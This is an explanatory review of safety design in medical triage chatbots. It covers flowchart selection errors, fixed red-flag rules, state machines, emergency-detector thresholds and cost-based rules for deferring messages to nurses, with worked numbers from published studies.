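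Other language models simulated the patients in the tests. The chatbot picked the intended flowchart for 84.7% of opening statements, with a range of 79.6% to 90.6% depending on which model wrote them. In a separate test, which used single pairs of question and reply rather than whole conversations, it handled 99.1% of replies acceptably, including cases where it stayed at the same step and asked for confirmation. If a typical path has five questions and the errors are independent, the chance of choosing the right flowchart and completing it without a mistake is 0.847 × 0.991⁵, or about 81%. With perfect selection it would be nearly 96%, so about four fifths of the failures would start with the choice of flowchart.

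One simulated patient was a 12-year-old girl with a strange, uncomfortable feeling in her chest that was making her a bit anxious. The chatbot opened the flowchart for anxiety instead of the one for chest pain. It could then interpret every reply correctly and still never reach the questions that separate a pulled muscle from a heart problem. A reviewer who checked only the individual steps would see no mistake. In another case, the parent of an eight-month-old described a runny nose, a slightly raised temperature and constant rubbing of one ear, and the chatbot chose the flowchart for crying infants.

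Choosing the wrong flowchart does not always do harm. The chatbot also confused "painful periods" with "heavy periods", and "itchy spots" with "general skin problems", and in each case both charts might well lead to the same advice. Liu, Yu and colleagues do not report how often a wrong selection changed the disposition, which is the figure a buyer would want.

They also suggest showing patients the three best matches, since the search step had the intended flowchart among its top three 95.3% of the time. Patients would then have to choose, and participants in the Oxford experiment chose among a chatbot's suggestions hardly better than at random. The present version cannot detect when it is in the wrong flowchart. The links between guidelines in ALLMTS partly address this, because a question can send the case to another guideline. A red-flag check on every message, whichever flowchart is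 open, would cover more of the dangerous cases.

### Rules that clinicians can change

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from real patients at Noora Health, a non-profit organisation whose nurses in India answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. The organisation replaced a language model that judged emergencies by itself with a system called TRACE. In TRACE, a model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) translates the message into English, then picks out symptoms from a list of 184 that clinicians wrote, along with details such as the stage of pregnancy. A set of 231 fixed rules determines whether the combination is an emergency. Reduced movement of the baby, for instance, counts as an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first. Nurses see the result, and the software sends nothing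 to the patient.

Of 427 real messages, 147 were emergencies. The old system caught 83 of these and TRACE caught 119, raising sensitivity from 56.5% to 81.0%. False alarms also rose, from roughly 44 to 73, as calculated from the published rates. The researchers also gave the model the new rules as text and let it decide. This caught 123 emergencies with about 87 false alarms, a difference from TRACE too small to distinguish from chance. As in ALLMTS, the written rules improved accuracy, and moving the decision out of the model mainly made mistakes easier to trace.

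With that traceability, staff can work out whether an error came from the rule or the extraction. In one missed case, a pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule for it covered only patients enrolled as high-risk pregnancies, and she was enrolled under general health. The clinicians could see that the rule needed widening. In a false alarm, a woman asked what to do if there was swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded that she herself had trouble breathing. The rule was fine, but the engineers had to correct the extraction. When a model makes the whole decision, the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart, and any change to the prompt may break cases that it used to get right.

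TRACE went live in June 2026 and has since processed 152,421 messages, flagging 18.7% of them. Clinicians have added 48 rules without having to retest the model. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms, compared with 38% on the test set. At the test error rates, TRACE would have flagged at least a quarter of all messages, so everyday messages must be at least somewhat easier than the test messages. But busy nurses may also leave some false alarms uncorrected, and Jagga and colleagues treat the nurses' marks as a noisy signal.

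TRACE still missed 28 of the 147 emergencies in the test. It cannot catch a symptom missing from its list and, unlike a nurse, it does not ask patients for missing facts. Rules of this kind therefore need other safeguards.

### Red-flag rules outside the model

The most predictable safeguard is a short list of fixed rules that runs before any language model sees the message. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail, for a chatbot that answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in India. The chatbot first searches each message for patterns such as "heavy bleeding", "can't breathe" or "want to die". If it finds a match, it sends a message that experts wrote in advance, such as an instruction to seek emergency care or the number of a crisis line. The language model is not involved in this step, so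 it cannot soften the wording or be prompted to withhold the message.

Fixed patterns can miss emergencies. The program looks for words like "no", "not" and "denies" in the 50 characters before a match and ignores the match if it finds one, so that "no heavy bleeding" does not raise an alarm. As the paper describes it, this rule would also ignore the match in "I do not know what to do, heavy bleeding since morning". Frightened people write sentences like that, so builders should test for them.

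A second check catches descriptions that fit no pattern. It turns the message into numbers, much as ALLMTS does with its guidelines, and compares it with 22 standard descriptions of emergency symptoms. A similarity above 0.50 means emergency care now, and one above 0.30 means care the same day. Both checks take account of the stage of pregnancy or the age of the baby. For example, a fever of 102°F (39°C) calls for a doctor that day in a pregnant woman but is an emergency in a newborn. Messages that pass both checks go to the language model, which can still flag an emergency while it writes its answer.

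Experts wrote 150 test cases, 90 of them emergencies. The system flagged 78 of the 90, a sensitivity of 86.7%. It also raised 9 false alarms among the other 60 cases, so 89.7% of its flags were correct. Sensitivity was higher for immediate emergencies (95.6%) than for cases that needed care the same day (77.8%), which is preferable because immediate emergencies are more urgent.

The team also ran the system on 781 questions that real users had sent. It gave an expert-written message in only 17 cases. Four of these were emergency warnings, and experts agreed with all four. Nobody checked the routing of the other 764 questions, so the number of emergencies the system missed among them is unknown.

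### A state machine in control of the conversation

A red-flag rule checks one message at a time. A chatbot also needs a way to determine when to ask another question, when to stop asking, and what to do if the patient changes the subject. Many chatbots leave these decisions to the language model. Designers can instead use a state machine, in which the program is always in one of a few named states and can move to another only when a condition they specified is met.

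In *CLARITY*, Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for a Russian telehealth platform, where patients held 55,856 conversations with it during a two-month pilot. CLARITY has six states. Three are for greeting the patient, collecting symptoms, and naming possible illnesses and suitable specialists. The other three handle emergencies, forbidden topics and free questions. Smaller programs supply the signals that move the conversation along, and the system cannot make a referral until one of them estimates that the patient has given enough information. The language model, GigaChat, writes the questions and proposes the illnesses, but it does not control the order of events.

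In one published example, a patient reports high blood pressure. CLARITY asks about chest pain or a racing heart, then about vision, and the patient answers "yes" both times. CLARITY then switches to the emergency state and tells the patient to call 103, the Russian ambulance number, and to stay on the line.

A state machine is only as good as the conditions its designers wrote. The Kenyan agent, for example, closed its session at the word "thanks." CLARITY's weak point seems to be its test for whether it has enough information. In an earlier, smaller pilot, 31% of users said that it had asked too few questions. The mean consultation took 2 minutes 13 seconds, which Shaposhnikov and colleagues present as an advantage over a visit to a family doctor. Consultations may be this short because CLARITY stops asking questions too soon.

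### Choosing the specialist

CLARITY mostly routes patients to departments, and in the earlier pilot it referred them to 70 doctors in various specialties. To route a patient, the language model lists several possible illnesses, names a specialist for each, and writes a short explanation. A patient with pain at the back of the head might see two entries: a general practitioner for pain that comes from the neck, and a neurologist for wear in the spine.

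In the main result, CLARITY's top three suggestions included a correct specialty 96% of the time. The definition of correct was loose, because an expert also named three specialties for each case and any match between the two lists counted as a success. When both named only one, they agreed 77% of the time. The 360 conversations behind these figures were staged. In half of them, two doctors acted out a scripted illness, and in the other half, an actor talked to CLARITY.

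Shaposhnikov and colleagues write that this beats human performance at the first attempt, but they do not give a human score on the same cases. Nurses in the Chinese comparison of departments scored 85%, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly. With a score of 77%, nearly a quarter of patients who book the first specialist on the list would probably see one whom an expert would not have put first. Some would still get good care, but others would have to wait again for another specialist, like the dizzy woman in the neurology clinic.

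### What the alarm threshold means for 1,000 patients

CLARITY has a separate emergency detector that runs alongside the conversation. It uses three kinds of evidence from the whole exchange: which words occur and how often, whether any come from a list of critical terms, and whether the language model classifies the case as critical. A classifier turns these into a score, and a score above 0.11 triggers an alert. The developers trained the classifier on 2,114 conversations and tested it on 682 others, each labelled by three doctors.

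At that threshold the detector catches 49% of emergencies and raises a false alarm for 2% of other patients. Shaposhnikov and colleagues estimate that about 7% of conversations are truly critical. The table applies their error rates to 1,000 such patients and, for contrast, also applies the rates that the Indian maternal health chatbot achieved on its written cases.

| Per 1,000 patients, 70 of them emergencies | CLARITY's detector | Maternal health chatbot |
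|---|---|---|
| Emergencies flagged | 34 | 61 |
| Emergencies missed | 36 | 9 |
| False alarms | 19 | 140 |
| Total alarms | 53 | 201 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 65% | 30% |

The columns show how the choice of threshold trades missed emergencies against false alarms. Moving from the left column to the right would find 27 more emergencies and add 121 false alarms, or between four and five for each extra patient found. In the right column, 30% of alarms are correct, compared with 89.7% in the written test, because emergencies make up 7% of the cases instead of 60%. The columns do not show which system is better, since they come from different patients and the maternal health chatbot's emergencies include cases that could wait some hours.

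CLARITY's operators chose the lower-sensitivity setting in the left column of the table. Every alarm requires an on-call doctor to review the case and may lead to an ambulance being sent. At the table's rate, the two-month pilot would have produced about 50 alarms a day, and the developers write that higher sensitivity would double that number and overwhelm the staff. If so, limited staffing kept the detector at a setting that, at the same rates, would have missed about 2,000 emergencies across all 55,856 conversations.

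The true number may be higher. In the pilot, the system marked 7.4% of cases as urgent, but a detector with these error rates would flag only 5.3% if 7% were critical. It would flag 7.4% by itself only if about 115 of every 1,000 patients were emergencies, and it would miss 59 of them. Another part of the system may have supplied the extra flags, but the 7% estimate needs checking.

Every user also gets a fixed questionnaire about red flags, which Shaposhnikov and colleagues rely on to catch emergencies the detector misses. They do not report its sensitivity. If it catches 80% of emergencies and its misses are unrelated to the detector's, both miss 7 of the 70 emergencies. If it instead misses only patients the detector also misses, such as people who play down their symptoms, that number rises to 14. A second layer therefore helps most when it uses different information, so a direct question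 about chest pain adds more than another program that reads the same vague message.

The developers plan to lower the threshold to 0.05, have the language model judge each alarm three times, and keep the alarms it confirms at least twice. This could raise sensitivity without sending the doctors too many alarms. But ALLMTS's baseline model repeated many of its mistakes on every run, and this model may likewise make the same mistake in all three judgments.

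### Staying within scope and failing safely

Developers also limit what a system will discuss. CLARITY's filter for forbidden topics rejects requests for programming help, for example, and wrongly blocks fewer than 1.5% of acceptable messages. *A Safety-First Gateway Architecture for Trusted Public Health Resource Navigation* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a stricter system, a web service for mothers and families in South Carolina. The service searches a collection of 269 public resources and must name the ones it uses. It does not offer diagnosis, treatment advice or triage. If the search finds nothing relevant, it returns a standard reply instead of generating one.

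A narrow scope prevents many errors, but people in danger still write to services that were never meant for them. A system should therefore check for emergencies before it checks whether a question is off-topic, and a refusal should still tell the user where to get urgent help. The maternal health chatbot rejected 13 of the 781 real questions as outside its subject, and experts disagreed with two of these refusals. One of the two was a response to a vague description of pain that might have indicated a crisis.

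The South Carolina service has a gap at the same point. Its diagram includes emergency detection as a safety layer, but the current prototype handles emergencies through instructions to the language model and a predefined reply. The instructions can fail whenever the model does, so they are not an independent safeguard. Torkian and Zhou checked that an emergency request produced the right message, which shows that the system can send it but not how often it would do so in real emergencies.

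Every component also needs a fallback, a fixed action for when it has no answer. The San Diego chatbot tells patients to seek medical attention if it finds no suitable flowchart. ALLMTS found no positive answer in 9 of its 566 cases and returned an empty result, which Janiszewski and colleagues rightly scored as under-triage. In a working service, such cases should go to a nurse, because a patient who sees a blank screen may take it as reassurance.

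The service should also show an emergency number and pass the message to a person if the language model takes too long or returns output the program cannot read. Fixed rules can keep working during these failures. The maternal health chatbot's first two checks do not call the language model, so a woman who writes in English that she is bleeding heavily should still get the emergency message when the model is down.

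## Setting the rule for when to defer to a person

CLARITY's operators kept their emergency detector at a low-sensitivity setting because more alarms would have overwhelmed the on-call doctors. Staffing is a real limit, but a threshold chosen this way doesn't specify how much staff time is worth spending to prevent a missed emergency. A builder can settle that by assigning a numerical loss to every outcome and choosing, for each message, the action with the lowest expected loss. The system should defer when its best automatic option has a higher expected loss than human review, counting the reviewer's likely mistakes.

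### What each choice costs

Suppose a clinic's system can treat a patient's message as not urgent, treat it as urgent and send the patient to an emergency department, or pass it to a nurse. The clinic assigns a penalty of 100 to a missed emergency, 5 to a false alarm and 1 to a nurse's review. Only the ratios matter. Suppose also that nurses miss 5% of emergencies and raise a false alarm for 10% of other patients.

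Let p be the probability that the message describes an emergency. Treating it as not urgent has an expected loss of 100p, and treating it as urgent has an expected loss of 5(1 − p). Sending it to a nurse for review has an expected loss of 1.5 + 4.5p, which is the sum of 1 for the nurse's time, 0.05 × 100 × p for missed emergencies, and 0.10 × 5 × (1 − p) for false alarms.

| p | Treat as not urgent | Treat as urgent | Nurse review | Cheapest choice |
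|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1.52 | Not urgent |
| 0.03 | 3.00 | 4.85 | 1.64 | Review |
| 0.20 | 20.00 | 4.00 | 2.40 | Review |
| 0.50 | 50.00 | 2.50 | 3.75 | Urgent |

If p is the probability that a case is urgent, the expected loss is 100p for labelling it "not urgent", 5(1 − p) for labelling it "urgent", and 1.5 + 4.5p for sending it to a person for review. Review has a lower expected loss than "not urgent" above p = 0.016, where 100p = 1.5 + 4.5p, and a lower expected loss than "urgent" below p = 0.37, where 5(1 − p) = 1.5 + 4.5p. The system therefore defers between those two values. If it could not defer, it would switch from "not urgent" to "urgent" at p = 5/105, or about 0.048.

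The message with p = 0.50 is the hardest to classify, but the system should not defer it to a nurse, because an even chance of an emergency is enough reason to send the patient to emergency care immediately. A system that defers messages with p near 0.50 implicitly treats a missed emergency and a false alarm as equally bad.

The band moves when the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Defer from | Defer up to |
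|---|---|---|
| None | 0.016 | 0.37 |
| A review costs 2 | 0.026 | 0.26 |
| A review costs 4 | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| Nurses miss 20% of emergencies | 0.019 | 0.14 |
| Nurses raise false alarms for 30% of other patients | 0.026 | 0.29 |
| Nurses make no mistakes | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| A missed emergency costs 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.064 |

As the loss assigned to the review itself rises, the band narrows from both ends, and above about 4.05 it disappears. If nurses miss more emergencies, mainly the top of the band falls, because there are few emergencies to miss near the bottom. Delay has the same effect. If waiting in the queue adds a loss of 10 units for an emergency patient, the expected loss from a review is 1.5 + 14.5p and the band ends at 0.18. At night, when nobody may open the queue until morning, the system should send more patients straight to emergency care.

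### What the rule does to 1,000 messages

Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are emergencies, and p is 0.005 for 800 of the messages, 0.05 for another 190, and 0.65 for the last 10.

| Policy | Reviews | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer between 0.016 and 0.37 | 190 | 4.5 | 22 | 745 |
| Never defer | 0 | 4.0 | 184 | 1,320 |
| Review every message | 1,000 | 1.0 | 98 | 1,590 |

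Deferral nearly halves the total cost of a fully automatic system by preventing false alarms. It misses slightly more emergencies than the automatic system because nurses overlook a few that the system would have flagged. Most of the missed patients are among the 800 whom no nurse sees.

Clinicians may reject the policy because of the 4.5 missed patients. In that case they value a missed emergency at more than 100 reviews, and the weight should go up. Reviewing the 800 low-risk messages as well becomes worthwhile once a missed emergency is weighted at more than about 315 reviews. Clinicians can debate this more easily with a table of expected outcomes than with a bare threshold such as 0.016.

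### Weights that nobody chose

A language model that recommends where to send patients trades missed emergencies against false alarms, even if nobody told it how. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, inferred this trade-off from models' behaviour. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. A model that refers patients at low probabilities behaves as if a missed emergency were much worse than a false alarm. If the only options are to refer or not, and a missed emergency is treated as R times as bad as a false alarm, referral starts at a probability of 1/(1 + R). A ratio of 5 therefore means referral from 17%, and the clinic's ratio of 20 means referral from 4.8%.

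The written cases came from the ChatGPT Health evaluation that Hua and colleagues cite. The main analysis used 576 of them, 64 of which were clear emergencies. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. The other models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases. Yet all the models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, ranked the cases well. For a randomly chosen emergency and a randomly chosen other case, they assigned the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time.

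This suggests that much of the under-triage came from the trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, not from poor medical judgment. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in false alarms. The trade-off doesn't fully explain the under-triage, because ChatGPT Health still caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers could not examine the tested version of ChatGPT Health, which is no longer available.

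Stating the weights in the prompt is also unreliable. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratio closely, but the Claude models adjusted less than instructed, and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning hardly adjusted at all. A builder can avoid this by asking the model only for a probability and applying the weights in code to decide when to defer.

Yamin and colleagues argue that no single set of weights is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably differ. A clinic can also raise the penalty for each review until the expected number of deferrals fits the staff hours available. *MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) does this while training a glaucoma screening system, increasing the penalty whenever the system defers more than its budget allows. The clinic can then see how many patients it misses because of its staffing limit.

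### Chow's reject option

The idea of penalizing a machine for refusing to answer comes from automatic character reading. Chow (1957) treated reading printed characters as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the cost-based model that researchers still use.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If every error carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection a penalty of c, the machine should reject a case when p, the probability of one of the classes, lies between c and 1 − c. At c = 0.2, it rejects when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Above c = 0.5, it never rejects, because guessing has a lower expected penalty.

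Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, regardless of who handles the case afterwards. The clinic's example would fit this rule if its nurses never made mistakes, and the system would then defer cases up to p = 0.80. Allowing for the nurses' errors lowers the limit to 0.37. A builder who assumes that reviewers are perfect will therefore leave some probable emergencies waiting in a queue.

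The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. In routing, this would mean using real cases to set the lower and upper ends of the band separately, instead of calculating both from the formula.

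### Coverage against error

Selective classification leaves out the costs and measures a system's accuracy only on the cases it decides without a person. Coverage is the share of cases decided this way. In the 1,000 messages above, coverage is 81%, and about 0.9% of the automatic decisions are wrong. When a developer raises the confidence required for an automatic decision, coverage falls, and the error rate among the cases still decided automatically should fall too. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier lung nodule model from the same researchers was 95.6% accurate when it decided only the 55% of cases where its confidence was highest.

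The error rate for routing needs to be split into missed emergencies and false alarms, because a single error rate, like overall accuracy, doesn't show how many emergencies were missed.

Raising the confidence a chatbot needs to route a patient without staff does not always make its routing more accurate. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that accuracy rises steadily with the threshold only if no band of less confident cases is more accurate than all the cases above it. A chatbot that is most confident about very short messages might violate this condition, since short messages often leave out the decisive symptom. Doku recommends checking the condition on held-out data before using a confidence threshold.

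Doku also finds that the reason for the uncertainty matters. When a system is unsure because it has little data, declining to answer improves accuracy almost steadily, including on hospital records. When circumstances have changed, old evidence can make it overconfident. In a test on film ratings split by date, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings broke this pattern of steady improvement as often as choosing cases at random. In medicine, if a new epidemic began with symptoms resembling a cold, a system that had seen thousands of colds would be confident about the wrong illness.

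### Learning where people do better

The share of emergencies that nurses miss varies with the kind of message. They may be excellent at recognising a sick baby from a parent's description but poor at judging a rash they cannot see. Learning to defer replaces the single staff error rate with an estimate for each case. Doku traces the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018), who used deferral to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and software, and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who treated prediction and deferral as one learning problem.

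*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. For each case, the system estimates the expected error cost of every available decider, adds that decider's fee, and picks the lowest total. For a message with p = 0.10, an automatic alarm costs 4.5 and an ordinary review costs 1.95, so the system defers. If nurses miss 40% of emergencies in messages of this kind, the review costs 5.45, and the system should send the patient to hospital.

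Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish two ways to train a deferral rule. Single-stage training learns the classifier and the deferral rule together, while two-stage training keeps an existing classifier fixed and learns only when to bypass it. A clinic that buys its software will usually need two-stage training because it cannot retrain the supplier's model. *CRS-Triage* (2026), a proposal for emergency departments, favours learning both together and criticises earlier cost-aware work for adding deferral only after training.

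The main obstacle is getting the data. Training normally requires every possible reviewer's answer to every past case, as DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*. Their method asks at most one reviewer per case, and it matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries. Even so, a clinic needs past messages with the software's score, the nurse's decision and what was actually wrong with the patient, and most clinics have little beyond the nurse's decision.

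### When a question costs less than a review

A system that is unsure can also ask the patient for another fact. Suppose a vomiting patient's message has p = 0.03, so that a review has an expected loss of 1.64. The system could first ask about diabetes. One patient in ten answers yes, which raises p to 0.21, and the others answer no, which lowers it to 0.01. The system then defers the first group, with an expected loss of 2.45 each, and clears the second, with an expected loss of 1.00 each. The average is 1.14, so the question is worth asking if the resulting delay and abandoned conversations add less than about 0.5. Asking it also cuts the number of reviews by nine tenths.

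Current models are inconsistent about when to ask for more information. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three models on 50 artificial patient cases, showing each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. The models had to give a diagnosis, request one more fact or defer to a clinician, and were not told how much evidence was hidden. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases when shown 75% of the evidence. Qwen 3.8 27B requested another fact in half of the cases even when shown all the evidence.

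Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after asking a question it chose, compared with 57% after receiving a fact picked at random, but its diagnoses were not reliably more accurate. Extra information may therefore make a model more likely to give a diagnosis without making it more often right. Fixed questions about long-term illness, medicines and pregnancy are a safer start, and the system should recalculate p after each answer.

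### Where the probability comes from

Everything above assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that 5% of the messages given a p of 0.05 turn out to be emergencies. A neural network's raw scores are rarely calibrated. Pakravan (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning*, trained a network to recognise cocaine use disorder from brain scans. It was right 80% of the time, but its confidence in some wrong answers reached 95%.

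Developers can correct overconfidence with a small set of labelled cases. In Platt scaling, the program converts each probability to log-odds, multiplies by a number A, adds a number B and converts back. It uses the A and B that best fit the known outcomes. With A = 0.5 and B = 0, a probability of 99% becomes 91%, and 1% becomes 9%. Under the clinic's rule, the change from 1% to 9% sends a message to a nurse instead of clearing it automatically.

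As long as A is positive, this correction cannot change the order of the cases, so a stroke that scores lower than a hundred ordinary headaches will still score lower afterwards. Calibration can also fail when the system moves to another service. Suppose a message has p = 0.10 in a service where 20% of messages are emergencies. In a service where only 2% are emergencies and nothing else differs, the same message has a probability of about 0.009, and the rule would clear it automatically.

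Average calibration scores can hide errors near the ends of the band, where a small error changes the decision, so a builder should check calibration there. If the system estimates a probability of 1% when the true probability is 3%, it is off by only two percentage points. But it clears messages at an expected loss of 3.00 each, when having a nurse review them would have lowered that to 1.64.

Setting the rule is harder for language models because they produce text, and there are several ways to get a probability from them. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) groups 27 methods by whether they use the probabilities of the generated words, the agreement between repeated answers, or the confidence level that the model generates as text.

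Where the supplier provides word probabilities, they arrive with the answer and take no extra work to get. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), they become less reliable after the training on human feedback that most chatbots receive. Asking the model to state its confidence takes only a line in the prompt, and stated confidence can be better calibrated in such models. But *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which studies models that read brain scans, cites audits in which stated confidence on wrong answers averaged between 0.82 and 0.97. A threshold of 0.80 would have let many of those answers through. Stated confidence is best treated as a raw score that still needs calibrating.

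Repeated sampling sends the same message to the model several times and defers if the answers differ. It multiplies the running cost and catches only mistakes that vary between runs, so it would have missed the telephone triage errors that GPT-5.2 made every time. Another option is to compare different models, which might make different mistakes. Doku found that disagreement within a group of models worked better than counts of past data when circumstances changed, though it did not solve the problem. Models trained on much the same text may still share an error, or they may disagree too often to be useful. Deferring whenever Yang and Wu's three models chose different actions would have meant deferring 69% of situations.

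### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible dispositions instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct one. The developer takes, say, 99 labelled messages that the model has not trained on. For each message, the developer subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct disposition from 1. For a 90% guarantee, the developer sorts the results from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If it is 0.85, the set for any new message contains every disposition with a probability of at least 0.15. The system can choose a disposition automatically if the set contains only one, and defer to a person otherwise.

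The sets will contain the correct disposition for at least 90% of new messages on average, even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new messages come from the same mix as the labelled ones. If a service opens to children or moves to another region, the guarantee no longer holds until somebody collects new labels. Doku describes adaptive versions for data that change over time.

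The 90% guarantee is also only an average, so if 2% of messages are emergencies, the sets could leave out the correct disposition for every emergency and still meet it. Nor does the method account for how much harm each error would cause. If the model gives home care a probability of 0.88, a doctor's visit 0.07 and an ambulance 0.05, the set contains only home care and the system routes the message without a person. The clinic's rule would send the same message to a nurse, because a 5% chance of an emergency is well inside the band.

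A developer can partly fix this by calibrating on emergencies separately. This requires at least 19 labelled emergencies for a 95% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. If 2% of messages are emergencies, collecting 99 means labelling about 5,000 messages. The guarantee is still an average over all emergencies, so a system could meet it while doing well on chest pain and badly on strokes.

### CoDoC, and a newer system for lung nodules

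The best-known clinical test of learned deferral is CoDoC, which Google researchers developed for medical images. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) left the diagnostic software unchanged and trained a small program on the software's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. For every score, the program estimates whether the software or the clinicians are more likely to be right, and it defers when the clinicians are. It smooths these estimates because many different thresholds would otherwise fit a small data set equally well.

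The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Two readers normally examine each image there, with a third opinion if necessary.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

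Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The published summary reports 25% fewer false positives, but the rates in the table imply a reduction closer to 20%.

A second test, closer to patient routing, used chest X-rays from three centres in Bangladesh, where the X-ray helped determine who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points while sending roughly a quarter to a third of the X-rays to a radiologist. It did not improve the two strongest systems. Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better deferral rule could have improved them by letting the program use up to ten separate bands and train on the test cases themselves. Even then, there was almost nothing to gain, because those two systems were much better than the radiologists and the systems' scores could not be used to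 identify the cases in which a radiologist would have been right.

A clinic can run the same check on its own past messages before paying for a deferral feature. The CoDoC study was only a simulation on old records, and Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) state in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that it did not take place in real clinical settings. The radiologists had read an ordinary mix of images and might perform differently if they saw only the difficult ones.

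Newer systems use language models. In *ConfTriage*, a model takes a written description of a lung nodule and outputs the probability that it is cancer. Platt scaling corrects that probability, and the system defers cases that are too close to 50%. It decided 76.5% of cases itself, with an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 88.2%. It deferred the rest to a specialised image model, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with human reviewers. Islam and colleagues also built the descriptions from features that radiologists had already rated. A deferral range centred on 50% gives a missed cancer no more weight than a false alarm, which few clinics would want.

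Zhan's glaucoma system can defer to any of 12 eye specialists, depending on who is available. On 899 test images, it lowered the combined penalty for errors and reviews compared with software alone, although one of the three image collections contained no specialists' decisions. If no specialist is available, the software's answer stands. That may be acceptable for a disease that progresses slowly, like glaucoma, but in urgent care the system should choose the more urgent disposition when nobody can review a case inside the band.

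### Cases to defer whatever the score

Some cases should go to a person even when the estimated risk is low. Typical rules cover small children, pregnancy and patients who ask to speak to a person. Unlike deferral for uncertainty, these rules do not depend on the model's score, and a high-confidence score should never override them.

The cost calculation can test whether such a rule makes sense. Suppose the system gives a child's message a p of 0.005. If that estimate is right, deferring the message costs about 1 unit more than clearing it. But the rule lowers the expected cost if the true risk among such children is above 0.016, which is plausible for a system that learned mostly from adults. A clinic that later collects enough children's cases can measure the risk and relax the rule. The clinic may also give more weight to a missed emergency in a child, which lowers the threshold further.

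Accuracy is not the only reason to honour a patient's request for a person. A patient who asks for a nurse may not trust the software, may be unable to describe the problem in writing, or may want to say something private. The system should pass such patients on without making them argue, but still check their messages for emergencies while they wait.

Red-flag warnings should reach the patient before staff review, because waiting for review would delay them. If a patient reports crushing chest pain, the system should immediately show the instruction to call an ambulance and alert a member of staff at the same time. Yamin and colleagues note that hospital protocols for stroke, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and heart attacks already deliberately accept false alarms. In effect, clinicians weighed the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed cases when they set these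 protocols.

The program should run these rules before it checks p, and record which rule caused each deferral. Otherwise a clinic with too many reviews cannot tell whether to adjust the band, correct a rule or hire another nurse.

### Confident errors

A system that defers to a person only when its confidence is low will not defer the mistakes it is confident about. CoDoC's failure with the two strongest tuberculosis systems shows that this problem can remain whatever threshold is chosen.

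Confident errors have at least two causes, which need different fixes. One is a wrong probability, as when a message describes a stroke clearly enough for a nurse to recognize, but the model gives it a p of 0.002. Calibration helps if the model is overconfident in general, but not if it misranks strokes. To catch misranked strokes, the system needs evidence besides the model's confidence. Zhan's system, for example, also considers image quality, how unusual the image is, and whether separate measurements of the eye agree with the software's answer. A routing system could check for an unusual language mix, a very short message, or a red-flag phrase that does not fit the chosen disposition.

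In other cases the probability is right but the patient is still in danger. Perhaps one in 200 people who write only that they are throwing up has a condition as serious as diabetic ketoacidosis. A p of 0.005 is then calibrated, but the rule clears all 200, including the one who is seriously ill. A better confidence score would not help identify that patient, because the message lacks the necessary information and the system has to ask for it.

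The remaining option is to send every low-risk message to a nurse. In the example above, nurses would have to review about 210 messages to find each additional emergency, and they would still miss one emergency in 20. A less time-consuming safeguard is to send them a random sample of the messages the system would have cleared. If 190 such messages contain no emergency, the clinic can be 95% confident that the risk among cleared messages is below 0.016, the point at which deferral becomes worthwhile. The sample has to be random because messages the model flags as doubtful provide no evidence about those it classifies with confidence.

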